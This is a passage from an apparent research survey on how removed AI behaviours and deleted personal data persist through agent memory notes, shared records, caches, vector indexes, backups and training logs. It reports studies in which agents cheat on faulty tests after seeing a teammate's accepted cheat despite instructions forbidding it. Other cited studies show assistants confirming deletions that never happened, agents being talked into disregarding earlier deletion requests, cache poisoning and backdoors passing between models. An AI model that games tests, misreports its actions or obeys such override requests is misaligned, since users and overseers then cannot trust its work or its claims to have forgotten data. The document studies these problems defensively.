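Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Let H be the original session and m the memory of it, and let sc(H) and sc(m) be the sets of situations that each one properly covers. The agent has written an overly broad note if

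sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

The note an agent saves to memory can cover situations that the user's words did not. For example, if a user says "Go ahead, no need to check with me" during a cleanup, the agent might record "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". The agent can also record a memory accurately but apply it too widely later. A raw transcript contains only what happened in the session, so any harm from it must come from the agent applying it too widely.

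Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Transcripts of the original conversations also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60%, but notes usually raised it more. Keeping transcripts instead of summary notes would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it. A note's wording is also not a reliable way to judge its safety, because the notes' breadth did not consistently predict how the agents behaved.

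The same thing happened when a user asked for sympathy about a painful event. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes that led it to prefer the user's weaker poem over a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Requests for tougher feedback had the opposite effect, and Opus 4.7 went from finding false flaws in about 1% of sound arguments to 60%.

A filter for harmful content would not flag anything in these sessions, because the user's request was reasonable and the note recorded it in ordinary language. The refund agent's memories would also be hard to filter, since many of them describe polite conversations with satisfied customers.

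### Grok searches for its own name

A system's past behavior can also return through the public web. In July 2025, users who asked xAI's chatbot Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got the answer "Hitler". According to xAI's explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison recorded on his blog, Grok had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about earlier posts in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

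This resembles the return of unwanted conduct more than a new habit, although the public account doesn't suggest that xAI had used unlearning to remove that conduct. Other people had published jokes and commentary about an earlier version's posts, and the new version read them as information about itself. xAI could delete Grok's own posts but not other people's discussion of them.

Grok had a related problem when users asked for its opinion. It reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said to match its answer to the company's views.

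xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives with every conversation. For questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, the new text said that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" and told the model to rely on its own knowledge and values. It also told Grok to avoid searching in these cases, to which xAI later added "even when asked". A separate line told Grok not to base its answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

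These instructions are meant to keep the meme out of Grok's context by stopping it from searching, and to give Grok a reason not to believe the meme if it gets there anyway. But both protections depend on the model recognizing that a question is about itself and then obeying the prompt. A question about recent chatbot controversies might lead Grok to retrieve the same pages without triggering the rule. The ban on searching also prevents Grok from looking up accurate reports about its own past when a user wants them.

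### Cheating learned from other agents

Agents that work in teams often share a record of what each has done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether bad conduct spreads through such records, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent runs. The agents had to solve programming problems from the ImpossibleBench benchmark. In each problem, one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for the faulty test.

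When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see one another's previous submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected according to whether it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from live teammates, and a problem that led one agent to cheat might also have led the next to cheat without an example.

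Vaid therefore also planted records with a chosen number of accepted cheats. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably came from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

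The weights did not change, so the record caused the difference. It probably worked in part by suggesting that cheating was allowed. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The record also showed agents how to cheat, which may be why so many still copied. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

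The shared record made cheating common, even though the agents' instructions forbade it throughout. Only a few agents cheated without seeing an example. The experiment does not show that training had removed the behavior.

When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. An agent's memory of its own past attempts can therefore influence it nearly as much as a teammate's example.

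Warnings helped most if they came early. In one warning, an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade bypassing it. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid recommends checking work against hidden tests before marking it as accepted. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to check a highly rated conversation against the refund policy before storing it as a success.

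Seeing an accepted cheat increased later cheating much more when the conversation continued than when only written notes were passed on. Agents that had seen one and then started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

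Liang and colleagues got a very different result on another set of ImpossibleBench problems. Their agents had spent ten sessions repairing tests that really were outdated, and often wrote down a rule, such as to update the test whenever it disagreed with the code. Given those notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the problems, up from 29%, though Claude Fable 5 was barely affected. The honest repairs may have done more lasting damage than the cheating because they left a general rule that a later agent could apply to any failing test.

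## Summaries and profiles that outlive a deleted memory

If an agent learns a bad rule in a session and writes it into a note, the rule remains in the note after the session is deleted. The same is true of a diagnosis or a home address that a user mentioned once and later asked the agent to forget.

### How memories come from other memories

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the steps that memory software such as Mem0 follows whenever new messages arrive. The software first searches the store for related memories. It gives these, the new messages and a few recent ones to a language model, which writes new memories. These can be extracted facts ("Alice moved to Lyon"), updates to older facts or a summary of the session. The software then computes an embedding for each new memory and adds it to the index. Later searches can return these memories, so the model writes new memories partly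 from old ones.

Much of what the store holds is therefore the model's own writing. In one run on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, the model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. The store does not record how information moves between these items. For example, a summary can pick up a detail from an older summary without showing where it came from.

Suppose the refund shop deletes every episode with an unrequested refund but overlooks the summary, which includes the claim that refunds please customers. When a customer complains about a late parcel, the software retrieves the summary, and the model adds to the customer's profile that they would appreciate a refund. This new record of the old habit is dated after the cleanup, and it will remain even if the shop later finds and deletes the summary.

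User profiles have the same problem. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a profile may stay active after the supporting conversation is deleted. Some systems that offer "forgetting" don't delete anything. One design in the survey keeps every old version of a memory and excludes outdated ones from normal searches, but a request can still retrieve them. Ding and colleagues describe another common approach, in which rarely used memories gradually lose weight in searches but the right query can still retrieve them.

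Deleting only the derived memory can fail too, because the software may recreate it from the original. According to OpenAI, the "Delete and turn off memory" control in ChatGPT deletes the information shown in the memory summary but not past chats. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. The summary may also leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, so users can't rely on it to check that something is gone.

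### Planted secrets and four ways to delete them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured what survives when an operator deletes only the original text. They took chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, and added a sentence stating a private code, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, to some of the user's messages. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an agent that repeated one must have got it from its memory.

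The memory stored each history as the user's original messages, the key personal facts in them, or a one-sentence summary of each session. The researchers deleted the code in four ways, with no deletion as a control, then tried to recover it by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and trying a jailbreak. The table shows how often the agent still repeated the code exactly.

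| Deletion method | Gemma 3 12B, original messages | Gemma 3 12B, key facts | Gemma 3 12B, one-sentence summaries | GPT-4o-mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 79% | 21% | 19% | 20% |
| Remove the code from the original text only | 0% | 21% | 19% | 22% |
| Also rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the code from every copy and drop empty records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
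| Replace the code in every copy with a redaction mark | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the agent used key facts or summaries, deleting the original text made no measurable difference. The agent revealed about 20% of the codes both before and after deletion, because the model that wrote the memories had usually left the code out. When that model had included the code, deleting the original text did not remove it from the key facts or summary.

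Real personal facts, such as a diagnosis, would probably survive more often than the codes did, because they are more relevant to a conversation summary than random strings are. Chen and colleagues' tests of useful recall also suggest this. Gemma recalled facts that can be paraphrased about equally well from original messages and from summaries (44% and 43%), but its recall of exact strings fell from 40% with original messages to 32% with one-sentence summaries.

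The zeros in the table also depend on the codes being exact strings. Software can easily find every copy of XQ7-VIOLET-3829. But if a user mentions having epilepsy and the summary says they manage a seizure disorder, a search for "epilepsy" will miss it. The researchers' test would miss it too, because it counted only exact matches. Rewriting the summary from the original conversation avoids having to find the paraphrase, but the operator must still have that conversation and remove every mention of the fact from it.

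Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they tested deletion on only 50 chat histories. Finding no leaks in 50 independent attempts would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The experiment clearly shows that an operator has to deal with the derived copies, but it is weaker evidence that any of the three successful methods would work on ordinary personal information.

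### Facts that other records give away

Even deleting every copy of a fact may not be enough, because other records can imply it. If a contract names a company, a filing names the owner and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse, someone can connect the spouse to the contract although no single record does so. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, built 456 secrets of this kind into simulated conversations that averaged 2,893 turns. They define successful forgetting with two conditions:

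D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

To remove a secret, someone must delete every message that states it outright and at least one message from each minimal group of other messages that together imply it. The average secret had about 16 such groups, but they overlapped, so deleting three well-chosen messages was usually enough and no secret needed more than five.

The researchers first deleted the direct statements and everything the memory system had derived from them. They then asked a model about each secret, showing it either only what the system's own search returned or all the surviving records that bore on the secret. With a store that retrieves single messages, the deletion reduced correct answers through search from 91–95% to 57–60%, but the model still answered at least 96% correctly when shown all the surviving records. Across all five memory designs, the surviving records revealed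 85% to 99% of the secrets.

A language model then chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, from twenty that the search had returned. This left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, although ten deletions per secret would have been enough to remove them all. In one case, the system answered only 4% of questions through its own search, but its records still held enough information to answer 54%. Someone testing that system by chatting with it would have thought that almost all the information was gone.

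Zhang and colleagues found that current search tools are bad at finding such a trail, even when a generous number of deletions is allowed. The researchers designed every secret to leave a trail, so their percentages don't measure how many real secrets would leave one.

### Asking the agent to forget

Most people can't edit a memory store directly, so they will tell the assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tests what happens then with a benchmark called BEMULA, in which 50 simulated users make 135 requests about information from earlier sessions. One user asks the assistant to forget a routine physical examination, and another asks it to delete all financial information. Other requests cover a period of time, replace an old preference with a new one, or concern something the user never said but the assistant could infer from other facts, such as how long they have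 lived in their home.

Each deletion request reaches the memory system as an ordinary message, not a call to a delete function, so the system has to recognize the request and act on it through the process it normally uses to write memories. The assistant in the script confirms the deletion immediately, whether or not the memory is removed from the store.

Each conversation also has a control version, in which small talk replaces the request. For deletions, a system gets credit only if it can recall the fact in the control version, so a system that never stored the fact gets none. The researchers tested six memory systems and a model that had the whole conversation in its context. In the table, the first percentage is for systems running on GPT-5.6-Luna and the second is for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

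| System | What a forget request can do | Requested facts forgotten | Unrelated facts kept | Extraction attempts resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in context | Instruct the model, but delete nothing | 27% / 54% | 73% / 46% | 28% / 33% |
| Naive RAG | Nothing; the system stores the request as another message | 15% / 13% | 67% / 65% | 13% / 12% |
| Mem0 | Delete or update similar memories, if the model chooses to | 9% / 17% | 80% / 87% | 5% / 13% |
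| LangMem | Delete notes that the search returns | 38% / 41% | 20% / 74% | 26% / 36% |
| A-MEM | Rewrite related notes, but not delete them | 33% / 30% | 59% / 54% | 25% / 21% |
| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation; updates run offline | 18% / 13% | 88% / 94% | 18% / 10% |
| SimpleMem | Affect only the notes for the stretch of conversation that contains it | 16% / 18% | 83% / 85% | 19% / 20% |

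LangMem on DeepSeek fully satisfied two of the 135 requests, and no other combination satisfied more than one. This standard is severe because a request fails if the system wrongly answers any question about it or any of three questions about unrelated facts, so ordinary memory errors count as failures to forget. The share of requested facts forgotten is a fairer measure, but it never exceeded 54%.

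Some of these low scores still overstate how much the systems forget. Naive RAG can't delete anything, yet it is scored as forgetting 13% to 15% of the facts. Replacement requests probably account for much of this, because a system can pass them just by giving the new value. On these two models, every system answered at least 62% of the replacement questions correctly. But the old value usually remained in the store, and no system protected it in more than 31% of extraction attempts. Requests to delete a single fact mostly failed, and Mem0 on GPT-5.6-Luna forgot none of those facts.

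LangMem did better at forgetting because it can delete notes during the conversation, but it can delete only the notes its search returns. The researchers had to turn deletion on because it is off by default. On GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem's success rate fell from 67% in the shortest conversations to 22% in the longest. LangMem also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as a user's street address. DeepSeek with the whole conversation in context made a similar mistake without deleting anything. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed on an unrelated fact, it said it didn't have the information.

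Recovering the deleted facts seldom took any skill. On GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 resisted only 2.4% of indirect questions, which ask for a fact without naming it. The model with the whole conversation in context was most vulnerable to messages telling it to disregard earlier deletion requests, resisting only 10% of them. This makes sense because the fact was still in its context, and the deletion request was only an instruction that another could override.

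One pipeline generated all of BEMULA's conversations, so real users might phrase their requests differently. Another model graded the answers, although it agreed with a human grader on 98 of 100. The benchmark deliberately leaves out delete functions that a developer could call, and a product with a well-built delete button might do much better.

Such a button still has to identify the right records. In the tests in *LEDGER* (2026), the software that connected the benchmark to Mem0 could delete only by record number, so a request that only described a fact deleted nothing through it. Matching the description to messages is not enough either, because Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that information persists when later messages depend on earlier ones. Some newer designs therefore track where each memory came from. Ohrimenko also found that models failed to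 delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it.

### Backflow between memory and weights

Suppose an operator does manage to remove a fact from every record. If the fact is also in the model's weights, the model may mention it in a later session, and the memory software may save it again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, introduced the term backflow for this and for the reverse movement, from memory to an unlearned model. They describe the memory's growth as

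M_{t+1} = w(M_t, m_t)

Cleaning the memory removes a fact from it, but the model can put the fact back when new material is written to memory. Unlearning makes the model less likely to do that, but it leaves the fact in memory, so the model can still copy it into later answers and memories.

Their method, synchronized backflow unlearning, cleans the memory first and then changes the weights. This order is meant to stop the memory from supplying the fact again while the model learns to forget it. The memory step puts the deleted records on a blocklist, which the search checks before returning anything. It then follows links from those records to the summaries and other items the system made from them. It removes items that depend only on deleted records and tries to preserve those that other records also support.

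The second step trains the weights to minimize

L = L_retain + λ · T² · KL(p_θ ‖ p_random)

L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The KL term measures, on the forget set, how far the model's predictions p_θ are from those of a randomly initialized model, p_random. λ sets the weight of this term, and T is a temperature that smooths both sets of predictions. This training is supposed to make the model uncertain, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong.

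Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. The forget set was 100 exam questions from the MedQA dataset. The last column of the table shows how well an outsider could tell whether the model had trained on a question, where 0.5 is chance.

| Version | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on unseen questions | Detecting training questions |
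|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory cleaned, weights unchanged | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights changed, memory uncleaned | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

They also measured the memory separately. After the cleanup, its accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained questions hardly changed (54% and 56%). On two other medical datasets, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 84% to 30% and from 68% to 26%. The memory step therefore removed most, but not all, of what it was supposed to.

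The table shows little sign of backflow. If an uncleaned memory strongly restored removed content, the version with changed weights and the old memory should have scored much higher on the forget set than the version that also had a cleaned memory. Their scores differed by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as the combined method's score varied between runs. Cleaning the memory made it harder to detect which questions the model had trained on, but this doesn't show that the memory had been restoring answers.

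Accuracy on exam questions is also a poor measure of forgetting here. The original model did slightly worse on the questions it was supposed to forget than on questions it had never seen. A model that had never trained on the forget set should therefore score about 90% on it from general medical knowledge. Reducing the score to 73% makes the model worse at those questions than if it had never trained on them.

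Another comparison in the paper fits better with the idea that leftover material in memory matters. On another dataset, accuracy on the forget set was 88.3% after deleting only the target entries and 72.0% after rebuilding the memory from the retained data alone. The weights were the same in both cases, so derived material in the memory may have been supplying answers. However, the paper labels this a test with 100 forgotten questions but gives the combined method exactly the same scores as in a test with 1,000, so it is hard to know which experiment the numbers describe.

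Wang and colleagues also ran their agent through a short cycle of storing medical questions and answers, using them, deleting some and then answering test queries. The search returned the deleted items 100% of the time before the deletion and never afterward, while the other items stayed available. The blocklist guarantees this result because it holds the identifiers of deleted memories. If the model wrote the same fact again, however, the new memory would presumably have a new identifier and the blocklist would not stop it. The paper also reports a case study in which content returned when only the memory or only the weights were cleaned, but a case study can't show how often this happens.

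Lin and colleagues built their memory store once and kept it fixed throughout their tests. No new memories could form, so no fact could pass from the weights into the store, and their tests can't supply the missing evidence.

Each step of the loop is plausible, but these experiments don't track a removed fact from the weights into a new memory and back into later answers. Backflow is therefore still mostly a reasonable prediction.

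Backflow could matter even if it were rare in any one session. If each session has a probability p of writing the fact back, and sessions are independent, the probability that it has returned after n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, this reaches 63% after 100 sessions. A direct test would delete a fact from an agent's memory but leave it in the weights, run the agent through several hundred ordinary sessions, and count the new memories that contain the fact. Repeating this with a model that never learned the fact would show how many of those memories came from guessing. The refund shop could run a similar test by clearing its agent's memory and counting how many new episodes contain refunds nobody requested.

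## Copies in caches, vector indexes, backups and training logs

If the refund shop clears its agent's memory, copies of the old habit remain elsewhere. The cache has replies the old model wrote, the memory database may keep deleted records on disk, last month's backup has everything, and the logs contain every conversation. Some of these copies can affect a customer today. The rest don't change the agent's answers until someone restores them or trains on them, though a thief could still read them.

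| Copy | Does the running system use it? | How removed content can return |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cache | Yes | The system sends an old reply to a new user |
| Prefix cache | Yes | The new model continues from the old model's calculations |
| Deleted vectors on disk | Searches pass through them but don't return them | Someone rebuilds the index with them in it |
| Backups | No | Someone restores them |
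| Logs | No | Someone trains the next model on them |

### Cached answers from the old model

When a semantic cache, like the one that sent the toaster reply, finds no close enough match for a question, it saves the question, its embedding and the model's answer (*Similarity Is Not Validity*, 2026). It does not check which model wrote the answer.

A cache that handles 40% of requests will still send the old model's replies to about 40% of customers just after the shop switches models. This share falls as the cache drops old entries to make room. But caches usually drop the entries used least often or least recently, so the old replies to popular questions last longest.

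Some newer designs make the old replies harder to find and remove. The cache in *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* lowers its similarity threshold when the system is busy, to answer more requests without the model, and raises the threshold or turns off when the system is quiet. Someone who tests the shop's agent at night might see only the new model's answers, while customers on a busy afternoon get old ones. The cache also builds its entries from logs of past questions and replies. If the shop empties it and the software refills it from last month's logs, the toaster reply comes back.

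An attacker can also plant a harmful reply in the cache. *Similarity Is Not Validity* describes attackers who send a question designed to make the model write something malicious, which the cache then serves to other people. If someone did this before the developer removed the behavior, the cache could still serve the reply afterward.

### How often caches reuse the wrong answer

No published experiment seems to have measured an answer cache after unlearning. The closest evidence concerns stored replies that became wrong for other reasons.

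Pan, Tian and colleagues tested caches on 3,225 pairs of similar requests in *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026). In 1,558 of the pairs, a change had made the first reply wrong for the second request, such as the user losing permission to see a record or a tool reporting a different result. The table shows results for caches that compare only the questions.

| Similarity threshold | Reused replies that were no longer valid | Requests that got a valid stored reply |
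|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21.2% | 43.4% |
| 0.80 | 15.8% | 41.9% |
| 0.90 | 10.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 6.0% | 38.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.8% | 38.5% |

A stricter threshold removed most of the errors with little downside. The researchers deliberately made almost half the pairs invalid, so the error rates don't show how often errors would occur in ordinary traffic.

Pan and colleagues' method, SafeCache, lists the conditions that a stored reply depends on and checks them against the new request. If it finds a contradiction, it never reuses the reply directly, and it has another model check some uncertain cases. Only 0.2% to 0.4% of the replies it reused were invalid, and it still answered 36% to 41% of requests with valid stored replies.

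Pan and colleagues did not test a change of model, and neither a stricter similarity threshold nor SafeCache suits that case. If a customer repeats an old question word for word, the similarity score is 1, so even the strictest threshold lets the old reply through. SafeCache would also find that the customer's circumstances match. Its checking model might detect that the reply itself is bad, but SafeCache doesn't send clear matches to that model.

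Cached answers can also become wrong as they age. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) studied cached answers based on web pages that later changed. They downloaded the pages again after an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. After a day, 14.9% of hits in a cache with a fixed expiry time for each kind of question relied on outdated pages. Another model classified only about a third of such changes as enough to make an answer wrong.

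Their system, FreshCache, estimates the risk that an answer is out of date:

risk = 1 − 2^(−1.5 · t / h)

Here t is the answer's age, and h is the half-life of the pages for that kind of question, the time after which half of them should have changed. The factor 1.5 makes the estimate more cautious for complete answers than for individual pages. FreshCache reuses an answer only if the risk is at most 10%. This allows reuse for about 18 minutes for topics such as live scores, with a half-life of three hours, and about two days for history and definitions, with a half-life of 22 days. This rule reduced outdated hits to 3.3%, and a version with a trained risk model reduced them to 0.1%.

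A model update makes every cached answer out of date at once, whereas web pages change gradually and at different times. FreshCache's formula has no term for model updates. It would keep answers about settled facts longest, and those facts include much of the knowledge developers want to remove, such as hazardous biology.

### Expiry, version keys and purging

An operator can limit the problem with expiry times. If every reply expires 24 hours after the model wrote it, no old reply can last more than 24 hours after the old model stops running. But if each use restarts the clock, a frequently used reply may never expire. Even a day may be far too long if the old model gave out dangerous instructions.

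A model-version key works immediately. The system saves the model's version number with each cached reply and searches only replies from the current version. The key should also change when the operator changes the system prompt or deletes documents from the retrieval store, because a cached reply may quote a deleted document.

Purging the whole cache when the new model starts is simpler, but requests then cost more and take longer until the cache fills up again. Deleting only the replies on the removed topic would reduce this effect, but the operator would have to find every paraphrase. Unlike version keys, purging can also fail if the operator introduces the new model gradually, because any server still running the old one can add replies after the purge.

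There don't seem to be any published tests of version keys or purging in answer caches. Both should work if the software applies them everywhere. An operator can check this by filling the cache with the old model's replies, switching models and asking the same questions again.

The operator also has to include caches of source material. FreshCache stores lists of search results and copies of web pages as well as answers. When it reuses a page, the current model writes a new answer, so the old model's wording doesn't come back. But if the page contains the removed knowledge, the cached copy still puts that knowledge in the model's context after the owner has taken the page down.

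### Prefix caches

A prefix cache stores part of the model's computation instead of its answer. For every token in a text, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. If two requests begin with the same words, such as the shop's standing instructions, the system can compute the keys and values for those words once and reuse them. The model still generates a new answer for each request. A paraphrase doesn't match because the tokens have to be the same.

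Keys and values depend on the weights that produced them. If the weights change and the system keeps the old cache, the new model computes keys and values for the user's question but reuses the old model's keys and values for all the text before it.

In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, to make Qwen2.5-7B better at answering questions about long documents. After each update, they compared answers from a fresh reading of the document with answers that used the original cache. The table shows scores after 32 updates.

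| Test | Before the updates | Updated model, fresh reading | Updated model, old cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking | 53.8% | 58.8% | 54.8% |
| HotpotQA | 7.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |
| 2WikiMQA | 9.1% | 12.8% | 8.7% |

Reusing the old cache canceled the whole benefit of the updates on the two question-answering tests, though it had made almost no difference after only four updates. It was harmless in 37 of a separate set of 72 tests on a smaller model.

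These updates taught the model something, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with unlearning. But developers can also use an adapter for unlearning, and an old prefix cache might cancel part of that update in the same way. This is most likely when the cached text contains the removed material, for example if a long shared prompt includes the shop's old conversations.

Cao and colleagues point out that existing systems check whether the text matches and which adapter is in use, but not whether that adapter has changed since the text was cached. Their method records the version that produced each layer's keys and values and recomputes only the layers that matter. It brought the model's predictions much closer to those from processing the text from scratch, while recomputing about 5% of the layers. To remove unsafe behavior, an operator would do better to delete the whole cache,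 since this takes only computing time and leaves no old calculations behind.

### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

The remaining copies don't reach users while the system runs normally. Many vector databases arrange embeddings in a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to its near neighbors. A search follows these links toward the vectors closest to the question. Erasing a vector would break the paths that run through it, and repairing them takes time. Databases therefore often use soft deletion, which marks the record as deleted and omits it from search results but keeps the vector in the graph.

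Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three such systems and deleted 500. ChromaDB returned nothing for the deleted articles, but all 500 vectors were still in its files, almost unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. The researchers couldn't read Weaviate's files directly, but the files grew after the deletion, which suggests the vectors were still there.

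An embedding is only a list of numbers, but a model trained for the purpose can turn it back into approximate text. The researchers tried this on several kinds of deleted records:

| Deleted records | What the reconstruction recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of locations, 6.2% of organizations |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no birth dates or record numbers |
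| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing |

The reconstructed text was far from a copy. On the 500 deleted Wikipedia articles, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the original wording, was 0.21 out of 1. The score was still about 0.07 when the researchers added enough random noise to make the vectors meaningless, because any fluent English shares some words with an article.

However, the reconstruction model recovered many of the names and places from the vectors rather than guessing them. When the researchers gave it random vectors, it often wrote a person's name but never the surname of anyone in the clinical records. They also picked 50 deleted articles with names and places that no remaining article mentioned, and recovered at least one correct detail from nine of them.

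The reconstruction model did poorly on intensive-care notes because it had learned from ordinary text and couldn't handle medical shorthand. After the researchers trained it on medical text and improved its search for likely wording, its ROUGE-L score on these notes rose from under 0.01 to 0.23. Some of the training text came from the same collection of 100 notes, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Still, the poor first result doesn't show that the records were safe, because anyone who copies the vectors now can keep them until a better model is available.

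Deleted face photographs were easier to identify. The researchers matched their vectors to the right person 99% of the time by comparing them with other photographs of the same people still in the database. This method wouldn't work for someone whose photographs had all been deleted.

Leaving deleted records on disk is a serious breach of confidentiality if the records are personal. An employee with access to the disks, or an outsider who finds a badly protected backup, could learn about people who had asked the company to delete their data. But the agent can't use the deleted records, because it receives only what the search returns and the search leaves them out. Questioning the agent would therefore reveal nothing about what is on the disk.

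Deleted vectors can still affect which other records the agent sees, because searches continue to pass through them. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared an index that still contained soft-deleted vectors with one from which those vectors had been removed, and report that 95% of the search results differed. Their test queries were very close to the deleted vectors, so most searches would probably change less. The different results could alter the agent's answers slightly, but they don't include the deleted text.

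### Backups and rebuilt indexes

A deleted record can return to the agent if someone restores a backup from before the deletion. The backup contains the original text and its embedding but no deletion mark, so the search treats the record as an ordinary one. Suppose the shop deletes its refund episodes in May and a disk fails in June. If an engineer restores the April backup, the agent can again retrieve several thousand examples of unrequested refunds. This can happen without an attack, and the engineer may not know about the deletion.

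Rebuilding the index can also bring deleted records back. An operator who switches to a better embedding model has to recompute every embedding, usually from the source documents. If the earlier deletion removed records only from the index, the new index will include them. A rebuild from the old index files can also restore them if it ignores the deletion marks.

Chakraborttii and colleagues did not connect a restored backup to a model, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens. They did find that vectors from a backup were as easy to turn back into text as those from the live system. They also point out that rebuilding an index doesn't remove earlier copies.

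The operator can prevent a restored backup from bringing back deleted records by keeping a list of deletions outside the backups and repeating them before the restored system goes live. The list should identify records without repeating their contents. The operator can also encrypt the records and destroy the key, which makes the copies in backups unreadable too. For personal data, the law may limit how long a backup can keep a record.

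Old versions of the model need the same care. Companies normally keep the previous weights so they can switch back if an update causes trouble. If the shop's retrained model starts refusing valid refunds and an engineer restores the old one, it will issue unrequested refunds as often as before.

### Old outputs as new training data

Training on logs can bring removed behavior back into the weights. The simplest case is when the behavior appears openly in the logs, as the refunds do in the shop's well-rated conversations.

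OpenAI has described a harmless case of this. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. A ChatGPT style called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of replies but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, because its training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures.

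The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that developers reused some of the model's own outputs as examples for further training, which made the model more likely to write the same thing again. OpenAI withdrew the style in March 2026 and removed the reward. But Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It therefore had to tell its coding agent, Codex, to avoid such language.

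Removing the original cause was therefore not enough once the outputs had entered the training data. The mentions of goblins were easy to find, so a developer could search the data for the word and delete those examples, just as the shop could delete every conversation with an unrequested refund.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering may not be enough, because a model can sometimes pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite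 animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before training.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which the student acquired capabilities or backdoors (hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input), not only favorite animals. The effect depends on several conditions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. A company that trains its new model on logs from the previous version would often meet this condition.

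Nief and colleagues found further limits on subliminal learning in open models. It occurred only when they trained the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. However, the original experiments also found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

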